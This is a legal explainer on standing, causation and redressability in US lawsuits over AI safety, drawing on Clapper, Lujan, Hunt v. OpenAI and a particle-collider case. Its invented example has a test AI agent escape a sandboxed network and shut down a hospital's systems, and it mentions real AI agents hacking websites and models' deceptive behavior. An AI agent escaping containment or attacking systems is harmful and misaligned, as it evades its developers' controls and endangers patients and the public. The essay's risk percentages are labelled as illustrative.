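# Standing, redressability and causation in suits to enforce AI safety obligations

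## What a plaintiff must show before a court will hear a case

Standing is the right of a person or body to have a court decide a particular dispute. In the United States, federal judges draw their standing rules from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real "Cases" and "Controversies". A judge who finds that a plaintiff lacks standing dismisses the suit without deciding whether the defendant broke the law.

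Standing matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because the harms that worry people most would fall on everybody at once and most of them have not happened. Each of those facts makes standing harder to show. Plaintiffs are still suing. In November 2026 a coalition of nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from developing new AI models, according to AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Two months earlier, in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published by the legal news service Law360, Kang (2026) had asked whether anyone can sue before a disaster strikes. The answer depends on fairly technical rules, which are easier to follow with an invented case.

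Suppose that Meridian, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), is testing a new AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on computers by itself. Meridian means to confine the agent to a practice network, but an engineer has left that network connected to the internet. The agent gets out, breaks into Lakeside Hospital's computers and shuts them down for three days. Lakeside cancels 200 operations and spends $4 million on repairs. Hillcrest Hospital, ten miles away, runs the same software, but nothing has happened to it. The scenario is plausible, since the AP report mentions AI agents that hacked companies and government websites in 2026.

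### Four separate questions

The merits of the case are whether Meridian had a duty and whether it broke that duty. The duty might come from ordinary negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care, or from a statute that requires developers to follow their own published safety plans.

Lakeside must show that the law allows it, in particular, to sue over the breach. A legislature can create a duty and leave its enforcement entirely to the state attorney general. Lakeside then has no private right of action under that statute (a legal rule that lets private persons, and not only the government, sue over a breach), though it could still sue for negligence. Under federal law, too, Congress must authorize a class of challengers, according to OpenCasebook, an online collection of law-school teaching texts. Congress did so for suits against federal agencies in the Administrative Procedure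 Act, which judges read as covering plaintiffs whose interests fall within the "zone of interests" of the statute at issue. Congress can also let nearly anyone sue by writing a "citizen suit" provision.

A plaintiff who sues in federal court under a citizen-suit provision must still show standing. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that judges must decide for themselves whether the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm.

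Standing also depends on what the plaintiff asks the court to order. They may have standing to seek money for Lakeside's repairs but not to seek a halt to Meridian's testing.

A plaintiff can win on some of these questions and lose on others. Lakeside plainly has standing but might still lose on the merits if Meridian took every reasonable precaution. A court can also dismiss a case for lack of standing without reaching the merits. Howe (2024) reported on SCOTUSblog that the Supreme Court did so in 2024 with a challenge by anti-abortion doctors to the rules on the drug mifepristone, and did not rule on whether the Food and Drug Administration had acted properly. So a developer that wins a dismissal for lack of standing has not shown that its conduct was safe or lawful.

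### The three-part test

The standard wording of the federal standing test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), excerpted in Oxford University Press's *American Constitutionalism*. A plaintiff must show an injury in fact, a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct (traceability), and a likelihood that a favorable decision will cure or reduce the injury (redressability).

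Injury in fact has several components, which Justice Amy Coney Barrett set out in her separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026). The harm must be "concrete", meaning of a kind that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as a basis for a lawsuit. Lakeside's $4 million easily qualifies. The harm must also be "particularized", meaning that it affects the plaintiff personally and individually, and "actual or imminent". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in the same case, summarized these requirements with a question from Justice Antonin Scalia, "What's it to you?" Lakeside can answer that question. But if a resident of the same town reads about the shutdown and fears what AI agents might do next, a federal judge would treat her complaint as a generalized grievance, one shared by the public at large, and she would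 lack standing even though her fear may be entirely reasonable.

Traceability requires a link between Lakeside's shutdown and something Meridian did. If the hospital's logs show an intrusion that might have come from Meridian's agent, another company's agent or a criminal gang, and no evidence favors one over the others, the link is guesswork. The link is also weaker when it depends on the actions of a third party, someone who is not in the lawsuit and is not bound by the court's order. If criminals had bought access to Meridian's model and used it to attack Lakeside, Meridian would argue that the criminals' choice caused the hospital's injury.

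Redressability is usually easy to show when the plaintiff wants money, because money makes up for financial loss. It is harder when the plaintiff wants an order about future conduct. Suppose Meridian has since released the agent's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, for anyone to download and run. A court can order Meridian to stop its own tests, but the order would not affect the thousands of copies on other people's machines, and a judge may well conclude that it would leave Lakeside no safer. The Supreme Court remarked in its mifepristone opinion that causation and redressability are often "flip sides of the same coin", a line that the anti-abortion legal group Americans United for Life quotes in its *FDA v. AHM Decision Analysis* (2024). In this example they differ, because Meridian caused the past injury but no order against Meridian would prevent the next one.

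Traceability differs from causation in injury law, which has two elements. But-for causation means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate cause means that the harm is closely enough connected to that conduct for the defendant to be held liable. Suppose an ambulance diverts from Lakeside during the shutdown and crashes on the longer route, and an injured patient sues Meridian. The ambulance would not have been on that road but for the escaped agent, and the injury is probably traceable to Meridian. Yet the claim would fail if the court decided that a road accident is too remote from a badly sealed test network to meet the proximate cause requirement. The Supreme Court noted in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that Article III does not require proximate cause. The judge decides traceability at the threshold, while but-for and proximate cause are part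 of the merits and usually go to a jury, so a plaintiff who establishes standing may still have most of the argument about causation ahead.

### Harm that has not happened yet

No agent has affected Hillcrest Hospital, and most people who would like to sue over AI risk are in the same position. The Supreme Court gave the strictest statement of what such a plaintiff must show in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a 2008 law that let the US government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, arguing that the government would probably pick up their own calls and emails to foreign contacts. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that this one was not.

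Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the harm the plaintiffs feared would occur only if five things happened. The government would have to target their contacts, use the 2008 law rather than another surveillance power, get the special surveillance court's approval, and succeed in intercepting the communications, and the plaintiffs would have to be on the line at the time. The plaintiffs separately failed to show traceability, because the government had other ways to listen in and nobody could tell whether any interception would happen under the law they were challenging.

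Hillcrest's chain is similar. Meridian must run another risky test, the containment must fail again, the agent must attack outsiders, it must choose a hospital, and the hospital must be Hillcrest. If each step had a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 3 percent chance. At 80 percent a step, it would have about a 33 percent chance. The Court gave no figure for how likely the harm must be, but the arithmetic shows why judges who break a feared harm into steps tend to find it speculative.

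Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (Breyer, 2013), argued that the majority had the law wrong. He wrote that certainty "never has been" the touchstone of standing, and cited many cases in which the Court had accepted a "realistic danger" or a "reasonable probability" of harm. He also thought the facts supported standing. The government had the motive and the capacity to listen, and it had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one plaintiff's client. Of 1,676 applications to the surveillance court in 2011, the government withdrew two and the court approved the rest.

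The majority answered partly in a footnote, where Alito conceded that the Supreme Court had sometimes found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm but added that the plaintiffs fell short of that too. A year later, the footnote's approach became the working rule, or close to it, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group had challenged an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. A state panel had already found probable cause that the group had broken the law, anyone could file a new complaint, and the state commission handled 20 to 80 such complaints a year. The Court unanimously let the suit proceed and wrote that future injury may suffice if it is "certainly impending" or if there is a "substantial risk" of it.

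A plaintiff who sues over a future injury must show that the injury is "certainly impending" or that there is a "substantial risk" of it. According to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014), a plaintiff in practice need only prove the substantial risk, because any injury that is certainly impending is also a substantial risk. The commentary adds that the Supreme Court tied its holding to "the circumstances of this case", which involved political speech and a possible criminal charge, and could require more in other cases.

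That caution seems right for AI suits. The Ohio group faced a threat aimed at its own conduct, with a record of enforcement against it, but nothing in particular would lead an escaped agent to attack Hillcrest. A better model for the hospital is *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), which Barrett discussed in *Bost*. Farmers of ordinary alfalfa sued over the deregulation of a genetically engineered variety. The Court found standing because they showed that the engineered gene had a reasonable probability of getting into their crops and that they were already paying to guard against it. A hospital would look more like those farmers if it could document how often agents escape, how they spread and which software they attack, and more like the *Clapper* plaintiffs if it relied on warnings from industry executives.

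If Hillcrest buys a $600,000 backup network, it can count the expense as an injury only if it has already proved the risk that the network guards against. The *Clapper* plaintiffs pointed to flights they had taken to avoid using the phone, but the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs "cannot manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. The alfalfa farmers' costs counted because the risk behind them was substantial. Hillcrest also cannot rely on the argument that if it cannot sue, nobody can. That is a natural argument for anybody trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the Court has rejected it.

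### Past injuries, future orders and the burden of proof

Lakeside's recent, expensive injury supports a claim for damages. It does not automatically support an order about what Meridian does next, because such an order is meant to prevent future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had put Adolph Lyons in a chokehold. He could seek money for that, but the Supreme Court would not let him seek an injunction against chokeholds because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Breyer quotes the general rule from a later pollution case, that the plaintiff must show that the wrongful behavior "will likely occur or continue". If Meridian has fixed the network, Lakeside may be in no better position than Hillcrest to seek a ban on further tests. If Meridian is still running tests the same way, the earlier shutdown is good evidence of the danger, much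 as the earlier complaint was for the Ohio group.

How much proof a plaintiff needs depends on how far the case has progressed. In the complaint, general factual allegations may be enough, and on a motion to dismiss the judge takes them as true and draws inferences in the plaintiff's favor. At summary judgment, when the judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, Lakeside must produce specific facts, such as sworn statements and server logs. At trial it must prove the facts Meridian disputes. The plaintiff must also have standing on the day it files and keep it throughout the case.

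This sliding scale gives plaintiffs only limited help when the harm is still in the future. The best evidence of how often Meridian's agents escape is in Meridian's own files, which a plaintiff can normally see only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The *Clapper* plaintiffs lost partly because they knew nothing of the government's targeting practices. Incident reports that developers publish may therefore be very useful to a plaintiff at the start of a case.

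### What a court can order

- **Damages:** money that the defendant pays the plaintiff for harm already done.
- **Injunction:** a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
- **Declaration:** a formal ruling on the parties' rights and duties, with no command attached.
- **Civil penalty:** a fine for breaking a statute, normally payable to the government.
- **Order to an agency:** a command to a regulator to take a step that a statute makes mandatory, or a ruling that cancels a step it took.

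Plaintiffs often seek more than one remedy. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 want financial penalties and a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* (2026). In federal court, a private plaintiff needs standing for each remedy separately.

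### State courts

Article III's limits on standing apply only in federal courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), and each state sets its own standing rules. Texas courts follow the federal three-part test closely. The North Carolina Supreme Court held in 2021 that its state constitution does not require injury in fact when a plaintiff sues under a statute that grants a right to sue. So Hillcrest might lack standing in federal court but get a hearing in state court. If Meridian then moved the case to federal court, a federal judge who found no Article III standing would generally have to send it back. But a looser standing rule does not create a private right of action, and a state statute may allow suits only by people who have lost money.

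### Is the doctrine justified?

The main defense of standing limits is the separation of powers. Courts settle disputes between people who have something at stake, and elected officials make policy. In *Susan B. Anthony List* the Supreme Court repeated that the doctrine keeps litigants from using the judicial process to "usurp the powers of the political branches". Without standing limits, anyone who disliked a government decision, or the lack of one, could have a federal judge review it. Someone who holds this view would say that Congress should decide whether to slow down frontier AI, because the question affects everybody.

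Critics of standing doctrine object mainly to its history and its inconsistency. *The Evolution of Standing and the Need for Foundational Realism* (2025), a student note in the Washington University Law Review, observes that neither Article III nor the record of the debates over the Constitution mentions standing, injury in fact, traceability or redressability. In *The Court Continues to Confuse Standing* (2024), the law professor Robert Pushaw writes that the Court invented standing in the 1920s as a discretionary way to manage its caseload. Justice Felix Frankfurter argued from 1939 that it was a constitutional command, and had persuaded his colleagues by 1952. The Court added "injury in fact" in 1970, and traceability and redressability in the next few years.

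Pushaw argues that judges, liberal and conservative alike, stretch or tighten the standing test depending on whether they want to reach the merits. He compares two environmental cases. In 1973 the Court granted standing to law students who said that higher railroad freight rates would discourage recycling, which would use up natural resources and perhaps spoil their enjoyment of nature around Washington. In 2009 it denied standing to an environmental group with a member who planned to visit a national forest that unlawful timber sales might affect. The justices accuse each other of much the same thing. In *Bost*, five of them held that a candidate for office always has standing to challenge the vote-counting rules in his own election. Barrett objected to a "bespoke" rule for candidates, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, thought that the candidate had shown no injury.

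The historical complaint is strongest where Congress has already legislated. If Congress passed a law allowing any citizen to sue a developer that ignored its own safety plan, a federal judge would still have to turn away citizens whom the breach had not hurt, and it is hard to call that deference to the elected branches. Justice Clarence Thomas made a version of this point in his *TransUnion* dissent. Pushaw would let Congress create such rights, but he would require the dispute to arise by chance, so a plaintiff who engineered it could not sue. Some advocacy groups might find that requirement just as awkward as the present test. The present test faces no immediate threat, since all nine justices in *Bost* accepted that a plaintiff needs a personal stake and disagreed only about whether the candidate had one.

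## Hunt v. OpenAI: a resident's suit in federal court

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who lives in Hawaii, represented himself in asking a federal judge to bar OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it could show that it had adequate safety measures. No AI system had injured him, so he was in much the same position as Hillcrest Hospital, and in September the judge dismissed the case for lack of standing.

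In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that before suing he had spent two years working with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to make regulators act before harm appears, but the bills died early. He wanted a pause, not a permanent ban. OpenAI would have to restore its promise to devote 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research, follow the safety framework in its own essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", reform its governance, and build safeguards for elections and Hawaiian culture. He argued that OpenAI had already endorsed these standards in public.

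A company's public statement of its intentions is not normally a contract with everyone who reads it, so Hunt could not simply sue over the promises and instead used them as evidence for other claims.

### The five claims

All five claims were based on Hawaii law. Hunt relied on the rule that a federal court can hear state-law claims when the parties are citizens of different states.

- Public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Hunt argued that OpenAI was interfering with public rights in Hawaii by releasing more and more capable systems without adequate safeguards.
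- The public trust doctrine, which comes from a clause of Hawaii's constitution about conserving natural resources.
- Defective design, on the theory that OpenAI's products are less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- Failure to warn users about known risks, such as misinformation and deceptive behavior by the models.
- Negligent design, on the theory that OpenAI put commercial interests ahead of its duty to take care.

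Hunt relied heavily on the public trust doctrine. In a July brief he cited a 2024 settlement and decades of Hawaii case law, and argued that the state led the nation in using constitutional principles to prevent "irreversible technological harm", according to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025). On September 17, the US District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently rejected this claim in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), because the doctrine sets duties for the state and its agencies, and OpenAI is a private company. Hunt had argued that government offices in Hawaii use OpenAI's systems, but he had not sued any of those offices.

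OpenAI also attacked the other four claims on the merits. It argued that the product claims failed because Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury, and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, as MLex reported in *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt might therefore have lost even with standing. The judge did not reach those arguments, because standing came first.

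### Harms that "could" happen

Hunt did not have to prove his facts yet, and OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries some risks. The problem was the kind of harm he alleged. The judge quoted eight passages from his complaint, adding emphasis, and each one contains "could", "may", "might" or "potential". Hunt alleged, for example, that professional services jobs "could face significant disruption", that AI systems may misrepresent Hawaiian cultural knowledge and language, and that tourism faces potential disruption from automation. The judge called these allegations conclusory, applied the phrase "highly attenuated chain of possibilities" from *Clapper*, and added that the economic and social harms were too general to be concrete.

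The complaint's weakness went beyond its conditional wording. Every forecast is conditional, and an honest plaintiff cannot write that AI will eliminate a particular job in Honolulu on a particular date. The alfalfa farmers in *Monsanto* were also forecasting, but they had evidence to support their forecast. Nothing the judge quoted from Hunt's complaint gave a probability, a sequence of events that ended with harm to Hunt, or a cost he had already paid. In his essay, he put the disruption of Hawaii's professional jobs within five to seven years, which is hard to call imminent.

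The judge quoted *Clapper*'s stricter "certainly impending" test but not its "substantial risk" alternative. That omission might change the outcome of a better-documented case, but it probably made no difference in Hunt's, since he had not shown how large the risk was.

Even the federal government can lose on this point. In 2025 the United States sued Hawaii after learning that the state was about to take fossil fuel companies to court over deceptive marketing. A federal court dismissed the federal suit because the feared effects on the government were hypothetical, according to the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General (2026), which had sought the dismissal.

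### Harms that all residents would share

Hunt also had to show that the harms would affect him personally. The judge found that he had described risks to Hawaii's economy, culture and social welfare without saying how they would affect him differently from other residents.

Hunt argued that his specialized knowledge of AI safety and alignment and his sustained advocacy set him apart from other residents, and that the Hawaii Supreme Court treats technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue as grounds for standing. The judge said that federal courts apply a stricter rule. A federal appeals court had held in 1988 that a plaintiff's "computer expertise" gave him no special entitlement to sue, and the Supreme Court had held in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) that an organization's long concern with a problem and expertise in it do not make it a representative of the public.

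The federal rule that expertise alone does not give a person standing seems right. Someone who studies AI risk understands the danger better than his neighbors but is in no more danger himself. If knowledge were enough, every AI risk researcher could sue every developer. A court that needs an expert's knowledge can get it from a witness in a case brought by someone with an injury.

If Hunt read the Hawaii cases correctly, though, he may have chosen the wrong court. He wrote in Scientific American that the federal courts were an appropriate venue because the case involved interstate commerce. In a Hawaii state court, his expertise might have counted toward standing. OpenAI would have gained little by moving the case to federal court and contesting his standing there, since the federal court would probably have sent it back.

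### Would an order against one company help?

OpenAI argued that an order against it would not redress Hunt's alleged injury, because its competitors would remain free to operate in Hawaii. It said Hunt had not alleged that OpenAI was the only company offering AI systems to the public, or that its competitors had adequate safeguards. Hunt replied that this ignored OpenAI's "overwhelming market position", and that relief against a major contributor to a problem is enough even if others go on contributing to it.

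He cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) for that principle. In that case, the Supreme Court let a state challenge a federal agency's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although nobody knew how much the regulations would slow global warming. The judge found that the case did not apply because Congress had authorized that type of challenge, and a litigant to whom Congress has given a procedural right can assert it without meeting "all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy". Hunt had no such right because he was suing a private company under state law, so he had to meet the normal standards.

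Immediacy matters here as much as redressability. Hunt's other major weakness was showing that the harms he feared were immediate, and a procedural right from Congress would have eased that requirement.

The judge held that Hunt had not explained how an order against OpenAI would help when companies with comparable systems could carry on, not that a partial reduction in risk can never count. Some invented numbers illustrate what Hunt's explanation would have to contain, though nobody has measured these risks.

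Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. If a court stops one developer and the other four do not change what they do, that chance falls to 7.8 percent. But the other four might hire the stopped company's engineers, take its customers and run the experiments it would have run. If its whole 2 percent is split evenly among them, each has a 2.5 percent chance and the combined chance is 9.6 percent again.

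| Assumption | Yearly risk without an order | Yearly risk with one developer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal developers, and rivals do not react | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Rivals take over half of the stopped developer's risk | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Rivals take over all of it | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| One developer carries 6%, the others 1% each, and the court stops the large one | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| All five share one flaw, so that all fail or none does | 2.0% | 2.0% |

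Hunt's point about market position fits the fourth row. If OpenAI accounted for most of the danger, stopping it would remove more than half of it. But market share measures customers, and the company with the most customers does not necessarily run the riskiest experiments, so a plaintiff would need evidence of OpenAI's share of the danger.

In the row where rivals do not react, the order cuts the risk from 9.6 to 7.8 percent, or by about a fifth. That plainly reduces the plaintiff's injury if the injury is the risk, but if the injury is the catastrophe, the order probably does not prevent it. The order would have averted a catastrophe in only about 19 percent of the years in which one would have happened with all five developers at work. In the rest, one of the remaining four would have caused one anyway. So the outcome depends on whether the judge thinks of the plaintiff's injury as being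 in danger or as being killed. *Hunt* does not settle that, because Hunt did not present a case of this kind.

The order Hunt asked for would have done even less to prevent a catastrophe than the table suggests, because it would have kept OpenAI's products out of Hawaii while the company went on building and testing them elsewhere. It might have reduced some local harms, such as misinformation from ChatGPT, but an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could cause a catastrophe whether or not OpenAI had customers in Hawaii. For that kind of danger, the figure is 9.6 percent both before and after the order.

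A plaintiff can try to answer OpenAI's objection by suing the main developers together, as the nonprofits did in November 2026. In the illustration, an order that stops all five developers reduces the risk to zero. In practice, a sixth, perhaps abroad, could still take over their work.

### The amended complaint

The judge gave Hunt until October 8, 2025 to rewrite his complaint, reasoning that Hunt "could conceivably" plead an actual or imminent injury of his own that a court order would remedy. Courts usually read the filings of people without lawyers generously, but Hunt is a lawyer, so the judge would hold him to a lawyer's standard. If Hunt failed to show standing again, the judge might refuse him another attempt. Hunt also needed permission to add new parties, so he could not address the redressability problem simply by naming OpenAI's competitors as defendants.

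Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked again for an immediate order against OpenAI. He had made a similar request in May, but it lapsed two weeks later when he replaced his original complaint, and he had not renewed it before the September ruling. On October 9 the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers argued again that possible future harms to Hawaii are not an injury, and that an order keeping the company out of the state would not cure them, according to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025). The legal press does not appear to have reported any later ruling, so it is unclear whether the amended complaint survived.

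OpenAI also invoked the political question doctrine, under which federal courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In August 2025 it argued that Hunt's claims were "general policy grievances" of this sort, as MLex reported in *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt replied that Congress had left AI regulation to the states when the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI laws from that summer's budget bill. OpenAI said this argument lacked merit. The judge declined to rule on the doctrine because a new complaint might make OpenAI's argument moot.

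This argument may be a bigger obstacle for later plaintiffs than it was for Hunt, because it could defeat even a plaintiff with perfect standing. But judges decide product liability and negligence claims every day, and the doctrine fits those claims badly when the plaintiff has an ordinary injury. It fits better when the plaintiff asks a judge to decide how safe a whole technology must be before a state's residents may use it.

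### Cousart v. OpenAI and the "town hall meeting"

The Hawaii judge cited an earlier California ruling, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs did have a personal complaint. They were software engineers who accused OpenAI of breaking privacy laws (Hughes, 2024, *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers*). The law firm Morgan & Morgan and its co-counsel filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against OpenAI and its backer Microsoft in September 2023. It made eleven claims, including unlawful interception of communications, invasion of privacy and negligence. Its main accusation was that the companies had trained ChatGPT and other products on personal information taken from hundreds of millions of internet users without their consent.

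The complaint opened with the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the last event in the history of civilization. It then compared AI development to a plane that many experts think has at least a 10 percent chance of crashing with everyone on board. Later chapters covered autonomous weapons and malware.

By May 2024 the plaintiffs had replaced this complaint with a 204-page one. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed it in a two-page ruling, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now* (Brittain, 2024). He wrote that the distracting allegations made it nearly impossible to tell whether the legal claims were adequate. The plaintiffs had spent more than three pages on copyright without making a copyright claim. AI might well raise grave concerns for society, he wrote, but the plaintiffs were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He allowed them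 to file a shorter version, and their lawyer promised to do so.

The Hawaii judge cited *Cousart* as a case about AI's risks to humanity, to support the point that federal courts do not resolve policy grievances. The citation makes *Cousart* sound more like Hunt's case than it was. In *Cousart*, Chhabria dismissed a complaint that was too long and unfocused, and Brittain's report of the ruling mentions no finding on standing. A person whose own data a company has taken also has a far stronger claim to personal injury than Hunt had. *Cousart* does suggest that warnings about extinction can hurt a plaintiff with an ordinary grievance, because the judge may stop looking for that grievance.

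### Is extinction a generalized grievance?

Neither case tested whether a plaintiff has standing if she alleges only that a developer's next training run may kill her along with everybody else. Many people worried about AI would most like a court to answer that question. Hunt wrote of "irreversible harm", but the passages the judge quoted concerned jobs, tourism, culture, security, misinformation and inequality.

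Death is about as concrete as an injury can be, but everyone would suffer it, and the judge in *Hunt* asked how the plaintiff would be affected differently from his neighbors. Taken literally, that test would mean that the more people a project endangers, the fewer of them can sue over it. The Supreme Court has not gone that far. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998) it found that a widely shared injury can support standing if it is concrete. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) it noted that each victim of a mass tort (a wrongful act that injures many people) suffers a particularized harm, even though the injury is widely shared. The *Cousart* lawyers' plane analogy supports the same conclusion. Each of two hundred passengers on a plane with a faulty engine has a personal interest in keeping it on the ground, and it is hard to see why they would lose that interest if the plane carried the whole population.

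The best reply to the plaintiff is that limits on standing protect the separation of powers. If a small chance of dying with everyone else is enough for standing, any of more than 300 million Americans can ask a judge to decide national AI policy, and one of them can win an order that the others would have voted against. Some of the others may accept the danger for the sake of new medicines. A defender of the plaintiff could answer that voters cannot correct a mistake that kills them, but this comes close to arguing that somebody must be able to sue, which the Supreme Court has rejected.

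The reply has force, but it is an objection to suits over small or doubtful risks, which standing doctrine already limits. The Court said in *TransUnion* that a person facing a future harm can seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". A plaintiff who proved the invented figures above would have a strong case, because a yearly risk of 9.6 percent amounts to a 64 percent risk over ten years. So extinction should count as a personal injury to each plaintiff, and the plaintiff's real difficulty would be proving how likely it is and how soon it might come.

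The evidence in the *Cousart* complaint falls well short of what Hunt would need. The complaint cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers questioned saw at least a 10 percent chance that future AI systems would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That estimate is alarming, but it has no date and covers all present and future developers. A judge would want to know how likely this defendant's next project is to cause the catastrophe, and how soon. Hunt filed before AI agents hacked companies and government websites in 2026, and a plaintiff who sues now could at least start with those incidents.

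## Sancho v. Department of Energy: stopping a risky project abroad

Before Hunt, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner had also asked the federal court in Hawaii to prevent a catastrophe. In March 2008 they sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which they feared might destroy the Earth. The collider smashes subatomic particles together in a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. CERN, a research organization with 20 European member states at the time, owned and ran it. Sancho and Wagner sued CERN, but most of the case concerned the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which had helped to pay for the collider.

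The plaintiffs argued that a collision might create a "strangelet", a piece of exotic matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. It might also create a tiny black hole that the Earth would fall into, or a magnetic monopole (a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole) that would start a runaway reaction. They admitted that scientists had competing theories about the outcome. In response, the government cited a review by CERN's own safety group, which had found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter.

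### Why the environmental claim failed

The complaint did not explain why a US court could hear the case. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found only one possible basis, the National Environmental Policy Act. The act requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of likely effects and alternatives, before it takes a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. It does not stop an agency from going ahead with a harmful project once the agency has properly studied the danger.

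Sancho and Wagner also relied on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before scientists have settled how likely it is. They cited two European policy documents, but Gillmor rejected the argument at the hearing because neither had become part of US law.

Whether the US contribution was a "major Federal action" depended on money and control. By the government's figures, the United States had paid $531 million of a $5.84 billion construction bill, or about 9 percent. Gillmor would not count planned payments toward running costs, because the agencies had only budgeted them. Earlier judges had found a 10 percent share too small in one case and a 6 percent share too small in another. The United States could attend CERN council meetings but could not vote. It had helped build 38 of the roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors,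 and the finished parts were already in Geneva under CERN's control.

The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing. In 2023, Congress added similar limits to the act, which now excludes projects with minimal federal funding and projects with minimal federal involvement whose outcome the agency cannot control.

### The appeal

Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Hawaii, California and other western states. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges ruled that he lacked standing for two separate reasons.

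The judges held first that Wagner had no injury. He had alleged at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a "speculative fear of future harm" does not count as one. They spent only a few sentences on this and did not discuss the physics, the safety review or the size of the harm.

Their other ground was that the United States had no control over CERN. The destruction of the Earth, they wrote, would be "in no way attributable" to the government's failure to write an impact statement. CERN was not a party because the plaintiffs never properly served it with the lawsuit, so a ruling for Wagner would not have affected the collider.

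This second ground is much stronger than the first, since it would have defeated even a plaintiff who had proved the danger beyond doubt. It also holds despite the Supreme Court's leniency toward plaintiffs who assert a procedural right granted by Congress. Those plaintiffs need not show that an agency would change its decision after a proper study. In Sancho, the agencies' decision made no difference, because the collider did not need their permission.

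According to Physics World, a Swiss court also dismissed a suit against the collider because CERN's treaties with France and Switzerland give it immunity from legal process in both countries. No court ruled on whether the collider was safe.

The Ninth Circuit did not publish its ruling as precedent, so later judges may adopt its reasoning but are not bound by it. The reasoning about control comes from an older and more authoritative source.

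### The dams in Egypt and Sri Lanka

The three-part standing test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires every federal agency to consult the Secretary of the Interior or the Secretary of Commerce, depending on the species, about whether a project it funds would put the species at risk. A 1978 regulation applied this duty to projects abroad, but a 1986 regulation limited it to the United States and the high seas. Conservation groups sued the Secretary of the Interior to restore the older rule.

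Two of their members swore that the change would hurt them. Joyce Kelly had visited the Nile crocodile's habitat in Egypt, where US officials were helping with the Aswan High Dam. Amy Skilbred had visited the site of the Mahaweli development project in Sri Lanka, where elephants and leopards lived. Both intended to go back. When a lawyer asked Skilbred for a date, she mentioned the civil war there and said it would not be next year. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that such "some day" intentions do not make an injury imminent.

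Scalia then argued that a court order would not help the two women. The judge could give orders only to the Secretary. The agencies that funded the projects were not parties to the case and denied that the Secretary's regulation bound them. The US Agency for International Development had provided less than 10 percent of the funds for Mahaweli, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that the project would stop, or do less harm, without that share. Scalia added in a footnote that the agency's role was to reduce the damage to wildlife, so ending its funding might have made things worse.

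Only four of the nine justices joined this part of the opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. But six justices agreed that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when a plaintiff challenges how the government regulates someone else, because the result depends on how that other party responds.

*Lujan* does not set a 10 percent threshold, since a project may depend on a small contribution or easily replace a large one. The plaintiff has to show what the other backers would do if the US money were withdrawn. In the collider appeal, physicists including two Nobel laureates argued that the project would continue without the US share, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief. Nothing in either court's ruling suggests that Wagner had evidence to the contrary.

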